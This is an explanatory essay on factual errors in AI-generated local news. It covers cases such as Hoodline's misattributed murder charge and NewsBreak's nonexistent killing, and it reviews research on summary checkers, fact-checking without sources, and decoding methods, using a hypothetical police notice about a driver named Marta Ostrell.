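Two of the officials in the housing story were real people in the wrong jobs. It named "Sury Kathri" as chair of Barnet's planning committee, but Khatri, whose name it misspelled, had left the council several years earlier. It named Rebecca Challice as vice-chair, but she is a councillor in Hertsmere, in neighboring Hertfordshire. These errors resemble the earlier example of the half-known county commissioner, though the software may instead have found an out-of-date web page about Khatri. Readers would have noticed at once if the article had named Sadiq Khan as vice-chair, but few people outside the council could have caught the errors it did make.

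In *How AI is polluting the internet*, Cracknell complains that the site's rewritten stories contain fake quotes, councillors, organizations and facts. He edits the *Enfield Dispatch*, one of the papers whose work the site used. David Floyd, who runs the company that publishes the *Dispatch* and the *Barnet Post*, worries that readers won't spot the inventions because they appear alongside broadly correct points. Tobitt emailed two addresses listed on the site, but one message bounced and nobody answered the other.

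### One Enfield for another

In November 2026, a site called London News North reported that a school in Enfield was becoming apartments for seniors. The story appeared to come from *Greenwich Time*, a Connecticut newspaper, and to be about Enfield, Connecticut, rather than the London borough. *A group of AI-generated local news websites* (Tameez, 2026) quotes this example from Press Gazette, which found that a group of such sites was confusing British and American places.

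The summary may have been accurate except that it treated a story from Enfield, Connecticut, as news from Enfield in London. Software that searches for "Enfield" could easily return the Connecticut article, and the newspaper's name might have seemed to confirm the match because Greenwich is also a London borough. Stored knowledge could have contributed if the model associated Enfield mainly with London. But a plain text search that uses no knowledge of either place would make the same mistake, so the case isn't good evidence that the model's knowledge of the better-known Enfield caused the error.

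Hoodline, which began as a San Francisco newsroom with human reporters, made a similar error about a person in 2024. It published a story headlined "San Mateo County DA charged with murder amid ongoing search for victim's remains". The accused was someone else, whom District Attorney Stephen Wagstaffe's office was prosecuting.

Techdirt's *AI Sludge Local News Site Hoodline Falsely Accuses San Mateo DA* credits a Bluesky user with finding the cause of the error. The district attorney's office had announced the case on X, where the account's name, "San Mateo County District Attorney", appears directly above the text of each post. This post began with the accused man's name, so without the line break the two read as a job title followed by a name. If the Dunsett Falls notice had come from an account called "Dunsett Falls Police Chief", the same software might have begun its story with "Dunsett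 Falls Police Chief Marta Ostrell".

Hoodline's article cited the office's X account as its source, which supports this explanation. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 825* attributes the error to a misread press release, which is consistent with this explanation because the post shared a press release.

The source was badly prepared, but the model also misread it, since the rest of the post should have made it clear that the office was bringing the charges. A famous subject would probably have made the error less likely. A model that received "President of the United States" followed by a stranger's name would have strong stored knowledge against the misreading, but it may have had little about who prosecutes murders in San Mateo County. People who worry about famous subjects would expect the opposite. The Nadal notification also attached one man's name to another man's story, but in that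 case the wrong name was the famous one.

Futurism's *AI-Powered News Site Accidentally Accuses District Attorney of Murder* (2024) reports that Hoodline added an editor's note attributing the mistake to a "typo", an odd description of an error that appeared in both the headline and the opening paragraph. The same year, Zachary Chen, chief executive of Hoodline's parent company, told CNN that editors oversee every article before publication (Gold, *A national network of local news sites is publishing AI-written articles*), but any editor who reviewed this one missed the error.

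### When the source is missing or false

NewsBreak, an app that collects local news, carried a story about a murder that never happened. The story reported that a "local resident" had been found dead on West Broad Street in Bridgeton, New Jersey, on Christmas Day 2023, then discussed America's gun debate. A note at the bottom disclosed the use of AI tools. Police wrote on Facebook that "nothing even similar to this story occurred" (Kennedy, *Another fake murder is reported. This one was generated by AI*).

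The software either had a false source or had no source and invented the murder. The published text is consistent with both explanations. It gave a street and a date but didn't name the victim, and it discussed gun violence, which is general background a model can add to a story about any shooting.

A few weeks earlier, NewsBreak had done the same thing with a story from the *Mid Hudson News* in Newburgh, New York. The outlet had reported a fatal shooting based on the account of a man who had heard about it from relatives, but no shooting had occurred. NewsBreak republished the story and added an AI-written commentary that partly blamed social media for the violence. People made the original error, and the AI-written commentary repeated it as fact, much as a model would have repeated the claims in the Minneapolis police release.

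An AI tool can invent content when it receives no source text, which is the extreme case of a thin source. In May 2026, the Danish national newspaper *Berlingske* removed seven paragraphs from an article. Its journalist had used an AI tool to summarize expert quotes from an earlier *Berlingske* story, but the tool hadn't received the story, so it made up the quotes, according to Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*. The paper suspended the journalist.

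Older software could leave placeholders in the text when data was missing. In 2023, Gannett, the largest newspaper chain in the US, published automated reports of high school games. These used templates, which are fixed sentences with gaps for details such as the teams and the score. When the data had no mascots for two schools, Gannett published one report with the template's labels for the winning and losing mascots still in the sentence. Readers mocked the reports, and Gannett pulled back from the experiment.

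A language model would more likely have called the teams the Eagles and the Tigers. That would have been a worse error, but far fewer people would have noticed it. The template left a gap that anyone could see, even if they had never heard of either school.

### The cases by failed step

The table lists each case under the step that most likely failed. Several cases could go under two steps, and for most cases the source text is known only from other people's descriptions.

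| Failed step | Product | Source text | What it published | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the source | NewsBreak, 2023 | False or missing | A murder in Bridgeton that never happened | None in Kennedy's account |
| Finding the source | *Berlingske*, 2026 | An earlier article that the tool never received | Invented expert quotes | Removed the section, suspended the journalist |
| Finding the source | Prism, Gallup | A text about a robbery in March 2020 | The robbery as news in July 2026 | None |
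| Dating it | Prism, Gallup | Probably a post about a drowning the year before | The drowning as if it were current | None |
| Dating it | Prism, Gallup | Unknown | A council decision dated one day late | None |
| Dating it | Prism, drum site | An outdated table of test results | Rankings that no longer held | General statement about correcting mistakes |
| Matching places | London News North, 2026 | A story about Enfield, Connecticut | The same story as London news | None in Tameez's account |
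| Matching names | Hoodline, 2024 | A prosecutor's post about an accused man | The prosecutor charged with murder | Called it a "typo" |
| Matching names | Prism, Michigan | A report that withheld a child's name | The child's real name | Removed the name |
| Writing the summary | Prism, Michigan | Other outlets' reports | A wrong location, figure and reason | Corrected after complaints |
| Writing the summary | North London News, 2025 | Other outlets' reports | Invented people, quotes and organizations | None |
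| Writing the summary | Gannett, 2023 | Game data without mascots | Template labels in place of mascots | Pulled back |

Nine of the twelve rows describe failures in steps before the writing. That proportion depends on how one splits the cases, since Prism accounts for half of the rows and North London News made many separate errors. Still, an experiment that gives a model one clean, dated document, as almost all the experiments described earlier do, would miss most of these failures.

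### Why these cases can't give an error rate

The error rate of Prism's Grand Traverse site is unknown because nobody counted its accurate stories. At two to six stories a day, the site would have published 200 to 600 in 100 days. Interlochen Public Radio described three articles with factual errors, which would be 0.5% to 1.5% of that total, a respectable record. But the station didn't set out to check every story, and if it had looked at only 30, the error rate among those would be 10%.

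Tobitt's list of dozens of AI mistakes in journalism has the same limitation, though one entry does include a total. A reporter for the Dutch newspaper *NRC* checked 53 blog posts by Peter Vandermeersch, a former newspaper executive who had used chatbots to summarize reports, and found quotes he couldn't verify in 15 of them (28%). That figure reflects only one man's working habits.

Which errors became known also depended on who was in a position to notice them. City officials caught the errors in Gallup, police caught the one in Bridgeton, and rival publishers complained about North London News. Techdirt's writer, who lives in San Mateo County, saw the Hoodline story in Google News. Ezell, the chicken farmer, commented on his picture when a reporter showed it to him. None of these reports describes a private person who found a false statement about themselves and got it corrected without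 help.

Suppose a product makes 100 errors about public officials and 100 about private people, and outsiders notice 50 of the first group and five of the second. A list of known errors would suggest that the product made ten times as many errors about officials, although it made the same number about each group. Koren told Spin Class that most of Prism's sites had very little traffic and many had virtually no readers, so errors on those sites could have stayed up for as long as the sites did.

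Even professionals miss errors about obscure subjects. The website The Editorial published a story claiming that a conservative media chain had replaced the journalists at 47 local papers with AI and that all the papers then failed. A writer on technology and media repeated it in *A right-wing media chain tried to replace 47 newspapers with AI*, then apologized when a reader warned him that it didn't seem to be real. One of the supposedly ruined papers was in Alabama, and anyone in its town could have seen that it was still publishing. It won a state award for general excellence two days after the story appeared, according to BirminghamWatch's *Another phony story. But (surprise!) some people still trust the media*.

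Even errors about famous people can take weeks to correct. *The New York Times* took more than two weeks to correct an AI-generated summary that it had printed as a quote from Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian opposition leader. But Poilievre's speeches are on record, so somebody could eventually compare the quote with what he had said.

Most of these products also published without an editor reading each story, unlike Coastside News, where someone checks the names and quotes in every AI report. Their errors show what gets published without that check, not how often a model makes mistakes. Most of the companies haven't disclosed which models they used, and Chen declined to name Hoodline's. Either a cheap old model or a poor search tool could produce the same false story, and outsiders would have trouble telling which was responsible.

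The cases also lack a comparison group of famous people. Local news products write mainly about little-known people like Marta Ostrell, so most of their errors will be about such people whether or not obscurity causes errors. To measure how often a product gets these people wrong, a researcher could draw 200 of its stories at random, find each story's source, and telephone everyone named in the stories.

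## Whether errors about unknown people can be caught or prevented

Officials and rival publishers caught many of the errors in automated local news, but hardly anyone could catch errors in a story about Marta Ostrell's crash. So even if models make no more errors about her than about a senator, more of the errors about her could go unnoticed.

An editor can check a statement against the source, which shows whether it is faithful, or against outside knowledge such as a database, a web search or a model's memory, which may show whether it is factual. Comparing a summary with the police notice requires no knowledge of Ostrell, but any other check requires a record of her somewhere else, and there may not be one.

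### Checking a summary against the notice

Suppose a model summarizes the notice like this: "Marta Ostrell, 58, hit a parked car outside the Dunsett Falls library on Tuesday evening and went to hospital with a wrist injury. Police suspect she had been drinking."

A source-based checker is a program, usually built on a language model, that tests a summary against its source. A typical one splits the summary into separate statements, finds the passage closest to each, and decides whether that passage supports the statement:

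| Statement | Closest passage in the notice | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ostrell is 58 | "Marta Ostrell, 58, of Dunsett Falls" | Supported |
| She hit a parked car outside the library | "a pickup truck struck a parked car"; "The driver was Marta Ostrell" | Supported |
| This happened on Tuesday evening | "At about 6:40 p.m. on Tuesday, March 3" | Supported |
| She went to hospital with a wrist injury | "An ambulance took her passenger to hospital"; "Ostrell was unhurt" | Misreading |
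| Police suspect she had been drinking | "Police have filed no charges" | Added detail |

Any of these steps can fail. A checker that finds only the sentence about the ambulance might accept the fourth statement, because most of the words match. Finding the relevant passage is easy in a 59-word notice, which the checker can read in full, but much harder in the transcript of a long council meeting.

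The usual test for these checkers is LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 29,320 statements from 11 datasets that people have labeled as supported or unsupported. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported statements a checker accepts and the share of unsupported ones it catches. Random guessing would score 50%. *ThinknCheck* (2026) reports scores of 75.9% for GPT-4o, 77.4% for the specialized checker MiniCheck-7B and 78.1% for its own much smaller model. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, November 2026) reports 79.5% for a system that combines the verdicts of up to three models, about the same as the best single model.

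The average hides large differences between kinds of text. These are the rates for Hobbs and Hinson's system:

| Statements checked | Supported ones accepted | Unsupported ones caught |
|---|---|---|
| All 11 datasets, average | 81.9% | 77.2% |
| Summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles | 95.0% | 57.9% |
| One-sentence summaries of BBC articles | 64.9% | 85.0% |
| Summaries of council meetings | 88.1% | 72.7% |

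On the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, the system caught 33 of 57 unsupported statements, while one of its component models alone caught 21. Much of the improvement came from checking long summaries one sentence at a time, which made a single wrong detail easier to spot.

False alarms are a bigger problem than these rates suggest, because most statements by good models are supported. If two statements in 100 are unsupported, a checker with the average rates would flag about 18 supported statements and catch one or two unsupported ones, so only about one flag in 12 would be a real error. Hobbs and Hinson warn that false flags waste experts' time and teach people to ignore the checker. With a thin source, false flags waste little time, since an editor can check each one by rereading nine facts.

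Short sources also seem slightly easier for the software. Hobbs and Hinson's system scored 81.0% on sources under 200 words and 77.4% on those of 800 words or more, although the two groups draw on different mixes of datasets. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells the system, but they have released its verdicts so that others can check the score.

None of these results separates famous people from unknown ones. The closest evidence is from *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), in which 13 models graded answers to questions against a supplied reference answer. When the researchers replaced the reference with a random wrong name, GPT-4o's grading accuracy on one set of questions fell from 98.0% to 70.9%. It often rejected answers that matched the new reference, apparently because they contradicted what it had learned in training. GPT-5's accuracy fell only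 from 99.7% to 99.3%.

The drop was larger for every model when the substitute was famous, such as Elizabeth II, than when the substitute was obscure. Lee and colleagues didn't test summaries, but if source-based checkers behave the same way, errors about Ostrell should be at least as easy to catch as errors about a senator, because a checker has no stored information about her that could interfere.

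### Checking without the source

Obscurity does the most damage when a model checks claims from memory. In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (October 2026), Lu and Setiawan tested what happens when a model can't recognize the names in a claim. They asked Qwen3-14B to judge 2,795 real claims, which fact-checkers had ruled true or false, without any evidence. Then they used software to replace names, places and dates with placeholders, and asked again. The software found nothing to replace in 241 claims, which left 2,554, of which 819 were true.

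| Result for Qwen3-14B | Names shown | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| True claims judged true | 42.1% | 13.1% |
| False claims judged false | 84.6% | 93.7% |
| Overall accuracy | 71.0% | 67.8% |

With the names hidden, Qwen came close to answering "false" every time. Doing so would have scored 67.9%, so the overall accuracy makes the change look smaller than it was. For example, Qwen's confidence in the claim that Russia had developed a new vaccine to fight COVID-19 fell from 1.00 to 0.00 when placeholders replaced "Russia" and "COVID-19". On average, its confidence fell by 0.28 for true claims and 0.09 for false ones.

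Hiding a name removes information as well as blocking recall. For example, nobody could verify that an unnamed country had developed a vaccine. To separate the two effects, Lu and Setiawan repeated the test with GPT-2-XL. Its training text dates from 2017 or earlier, before 97.5% of the claims, so it couldn't have memorized how those stories turned out. With the names hidden, it judged 68.6% of the true claims true, up from 39.4%, and its confidence rose by about the same amount for true and false claims. A second modern model, phi-4, behaved like Qwen. Lu and Setiawan conclude that Qwen's drop came mostly from lost recall.

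GPT-2-XL is a weak control, though. Even with the names shown, its accuracy was 60.6%, worse than always answering "false", so its results may not show how missing information affects a capable model. The difference between true and false claims in the two modern models is better evidence for recall.

When placeholders hid the names, Qwen called 93.7% of false claims false, but also 86.9% of true ones. A verdict of "false" was only 1.08 times as likely for a false claim as for a true one. If an unfamiliar name has the same effect as a placeholder, an editor who asks a model whether Marta Ostrell crashed a pickup truck will learn almost nothing from the answer "false".

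An unfamiliar name still gives a model more information than a placeholder does, so Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide a closer test in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*. They wrote 500 English descriptions of people and things that don't exist and let models answer "uncertain". GPT-5.4 did so for 92.0% of the descriptions and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 93.2%. GPT-5 Mini answered "uncertain" for only 6.6% and called the rest false.

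GPT-5 Mini scored well because its verdicts happened to be right. But a model can't tell an invented person from a real one who never appeared in its training data, so it would probably have called a true description of someone like Ostrell false too. "Uncertain" is the right answer in her case, but it doesn't help the editor. Checking from memory is imperfect even for subjects the models had a chance to learn about. On descriptions of real subjects, the best of the 14 models scored 84.9% and most scored between 50% and 70%, with half credit for "uncertain".

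Some fact-checking methods work better than others on obscure subjects. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) found that simple measures of the probability a model assigns to a statement failed on the rarest subjects. A method that reads the model's internal state held up better, as did asking the model to rate the statement. But the study measured rarity by Wikipedia page views, so even its rarest subjects were better documented than a driver mentioned in a police notice.

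A web search improved the results of the five models on which Qiu and colleagues tried it, but it might find nothing about Ostrell. It would be a mistake to treat an empty result as evidence of invention. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a checker that flagged any academic reference missing from a single database wrongly flagged 72.9% of genuine ones. The rate fell to 4.9% when the checker flagged only references missing from every database. That stricter rule works for papers because most are listed somewhere, but a private person may be missing from every database.

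### Asking for less

The simplest way to prevent added details is to request no more text than the source can support, which is about 60 words for the Dunsett Falls notice.

The evidence for this is indirect. Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2025), in *Lost-in-the-Later*, gave six models up to 50 short factual sentences from a Wikipedia article and asked them to write about its subject. They used software to estimate how much of each answer followed from those sentences. Answers tended to include more material from elsewhere towards the end, and answers based on only 10 or 20 sentences included a lot of it throughout. This is what the third view predicts, but the researchers didn't vary the requested length, and the models had probably already learned a lot about the subjects.

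The models in the study also used the beginning of a source most and the end least. A summary of a council meeting could therefore leave out a vote taken just before the meeting closed, and a checker looking for unsupported statements would not catch the omission.

Tao and colleagues also tested instructions that confine a model to the text. These are the results for Llama 3.2 90B in English:

| Instruction | Share of the answer supported by the text |
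|---|---|
| Plain request | 70.5% |
| Use only the text and add nothing | 75.9% |
| Draw evenly on all parts of the text | 61.5% |
| Both instructions | 78.7% |

In a separate test on meeting transcripts, the combined instruction raised the supported share of the summaries from 83.2% to 90.5%. The unsupported share fell by more than 40%, but almost a tenth of the summary content still lacked support. The instruction also included a warning not to omit details that seemed less relevant, which is odd because summaries usually leave such details out. The meeting summaries' automatic relevance score fell slightly.

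An editor can also tell the model what to do when a fact is missing. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) instructs models not to guess and to reply "I don't know" if the text is insufficient. In a news summary, the equivalent would be "The notice does not give the cause of the crash." Giving models this option won't always stop them from guessing. In the experiment with invented news stories, models could choose an answer saying a question was unanswerable, but they usually guessed anyway. GPT-5.4's readiness to answer "uncertain" suggests that newer models make better use of the option, at least when judging a statement.

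### Templates, exact matches and links

Another approach is to have the model fill in a form. In *SlotSum*, a system from 2024, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2024), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Entity Abstract Summarization with Facts-Template Decomposition*, split the writing of short biographies into two steps. A model first wrote a template with slots for details such as a birth date, then filled the slots from web documents. The researchers could then correct the slots using a separate set of facts. They compared the results with those of BART writing the biographies directly:

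| Method | Automatic factuality score | Points from human questions, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| BART alone | 0.416 | 1.46 |
| Template, every slot filled from the documents | 0.207 | 1.46 |
| Template, slots corrected where possible | 0.559 | 2.08 |
| Template, slots without a correction left blank | 0.585 | 2.05 |

The template by itself didn't help. Zhu and colleagues suspect that its slots pushed the model to find more facts and that it invented some to fill them. The automatic score halved, but in a test of only 20 biographies, people answered questions equally well using these biographies or BART's.

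The gains came from outside facts, and there are none for Ostrell. Under the strictest version of the method, every slot about her would stay blank. A newsroom could adapt the method by filling each slot with text copied from the notice and leaving blank any slot the notice doesn't cover, such as the cause of the crash.

If a summary must copy names, dates, numbers and quotations exactly, a short program can search the source for each one and flag any that are missing. It would catch "Chicago" or a misspelling such as "Ostrel", which no reader outside Ostrell's circle would notice. It wouldn't catch the injury wrongly attributed to Ostrell, because all the words in that claim appear in the notice.

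Exact matching also rejects correct statements. A rule in Hobbs and Hinson's system compares the numbers in a statement with those in the source. It caught 29 unsupported statements but rejected 107 supported ones. A strict match would reject "two people were in the truck", which follows from the notice even though the number two doesn't appear in it. Exact matching works best for direct quotations, which should match the source word for word. A simple search would have found that *Berlingske*'s invented expert quotes were missing from the earlier article.

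A summary can also link each sentence to the passage behind it, so that an editor or reader can compare them quickly. Open Council Network's *AI-generated content and accuracy* (2026) describes a looser version for summaries of council meetings. The site links each meeting page to agenda papers and recordings, and asks readers to check any claim that matters to them against the original. People review the output in some workflows. The company says it reviews every error report, corrects summaries where appropriate, and changes its prompts or checks if a report reveals a pattern.

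The page also warns that a meeting may discuss an earlier decision without making a new one, which is close to the mistake Civic Sunlight made in Concord. The page gives no error rates, so outsiders can't tell how well the safeguards work. The safeguards also depend partly on readers who have time to open an agenda and a reason to suspect an error.

### Subtracting what the model would have written anyway

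Context-aware decoding changes how the model chooses words. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, run the same model twice for each next word, once with the source and once without it. They then choose the word from

softmax[(1 + α) · score with source − α · score without source]

The scores are the model's raw ratings of each possible next word, and softmax turns them into probabilities. Subtracting the second score reduces the influence of what the model would have written without the source. At α = 0 the model writes as usual, and a higher α gives the source more influence. Shi and colleagues set α to 0.5 for summaries. The method resembles the decoding rule of van der Poel and colleagues but applies to every word.

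The formula is equivalent to giving each word a weight of

p(with source) × [p(with source) / p(without source)]^α

In the earlier invented example, "Chicago" had a probability of 0.30 with the notice and 0.20 without it, while "Dunsett Falls" had 0.28 with it and 0.001 without it. At α = 0.5, the weights are 0.37 for "Chicago" and 4.69 for "Dunsett Falls", so the correct town becomes almost 13 times as likely as Chicago.

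Suppose the model has already written "The truck hit the car because of". The notice gives no cause, so it makes neither "ice" nor "speed" more likely. If "ice" has a probability of 0.2 and "speed" 0.1, both with and without the notice, the formula leaves them unchanged and the model will still probably write "ice". Context-aware decoding can help the model reproduce a fact that is in the source, but it can't supply a missing one or make the model stop before it names a cause.

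Shi and colleagues tested eight models on two sets of news articles, and the new method improved an automatic measure of factual consistency for all of them. LLaMA-30B's score rose from 76.8 to 87.8 on CNN and Daily Mail articles and from 47.7 to 66.4 on BBC articles. The largest model trained to follow instructions improved less, from 90.4 to 93.1 on the CNN and Daily Mail articles. One article reported the death of an Irish actor named Lally. With ordinary decoding, the model called him "Pat Lally" and gave his age as 82, but neither detail was in the excerpt the researchers printed. With the new method, it wrote only that the actor Lally, best known for two television series, had died in hospital on Tuesday.

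The subtraction can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. In *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, Tao and Agrawal (2026) asked a model who played Dumbledore after the first actor died, and supplied a passage naming Michael Gambon. Ordinary decoding gave the right answer, but context-aware decoding gave Richard Harris. The model also answered "Gambon" without the passage, so the subtraction presumably penalized his name. This should happen less often with Ostrell, whose name the model would be very unlikely to produce without the notice.

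Most newsrooms couldn't use the method because it requires the model's score for each possible word, which Tao and Agrawal couldn't obtain for commercial models such as GPT-5.2. An editor using an ordinary chatbot can change the prompt but not the way the model picks words.

### Errors that start in the source

All of these methods treat the source as correct. If the police had named the wrong driver, a source-based checker would approve the wrong name, and context-aware decoding would make the model more likely to repeat it. The same would happen if software mistook an old notice for a new one. If transcription software mistranscribes a name as "Marta Austral", an exact-match check against the transcript will confirm that spelling.

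Errors involving namesakes are even harder to catch or prevent. Suppose two women named Marta Ostrell live in Dunsett Falls, one aged 58 and the other 31. A summary that leaves out the driver's age is faithful, but some readers will think of the wrong woman. A model asked for background might also search the web, find the younger woman's old speeding conviction, and add it to the story. A mix-up involving a senator would probably be obvious because there are so many other reports about the senator.

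An error in the notice itself is harder to detect when the person is obscure. Other coverage might expose an error about the senator, but there may be no other coverage of Ostrell.

### What a person can still check

An editor can check every statement in the summary against the notice in about a minute, preferably before seeing an automatic checker's verdict. *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), a review of research on fact-checking, cites studies in which people became worse at telling true claims from false ones after a language model had helped them check. An editor can also ask the police whether a notice is current.

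Finding an error in the notice itself usually requires contacting someone who was there. Ostrell would know whether she was driving, who was hurt and whether the police had the right Marta Ostrell. But she might not answer, or she might have reason to dispute an accurate account, so a careful reporter would also call the police.

If finding a number and calling it takes ten minutes, calling 20 people named in a week's police notices would take more than three hours. At Bay City News, checking took up most or all of the time that AI drafts saved, even without calling everyone named. A small paper could limit its calls to stories that connect a private person with a crime, an injury or a death, where a mistake would do the most harm.

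If there's no time to call, the editor can leave out the name. "A pickup truck hit a parked car outside the library on Tuesday evening, and one person went to hospital" is enough for most residents. An error in that sentence would do Ostrell less harm, although her neighbors might still recognize the truck.
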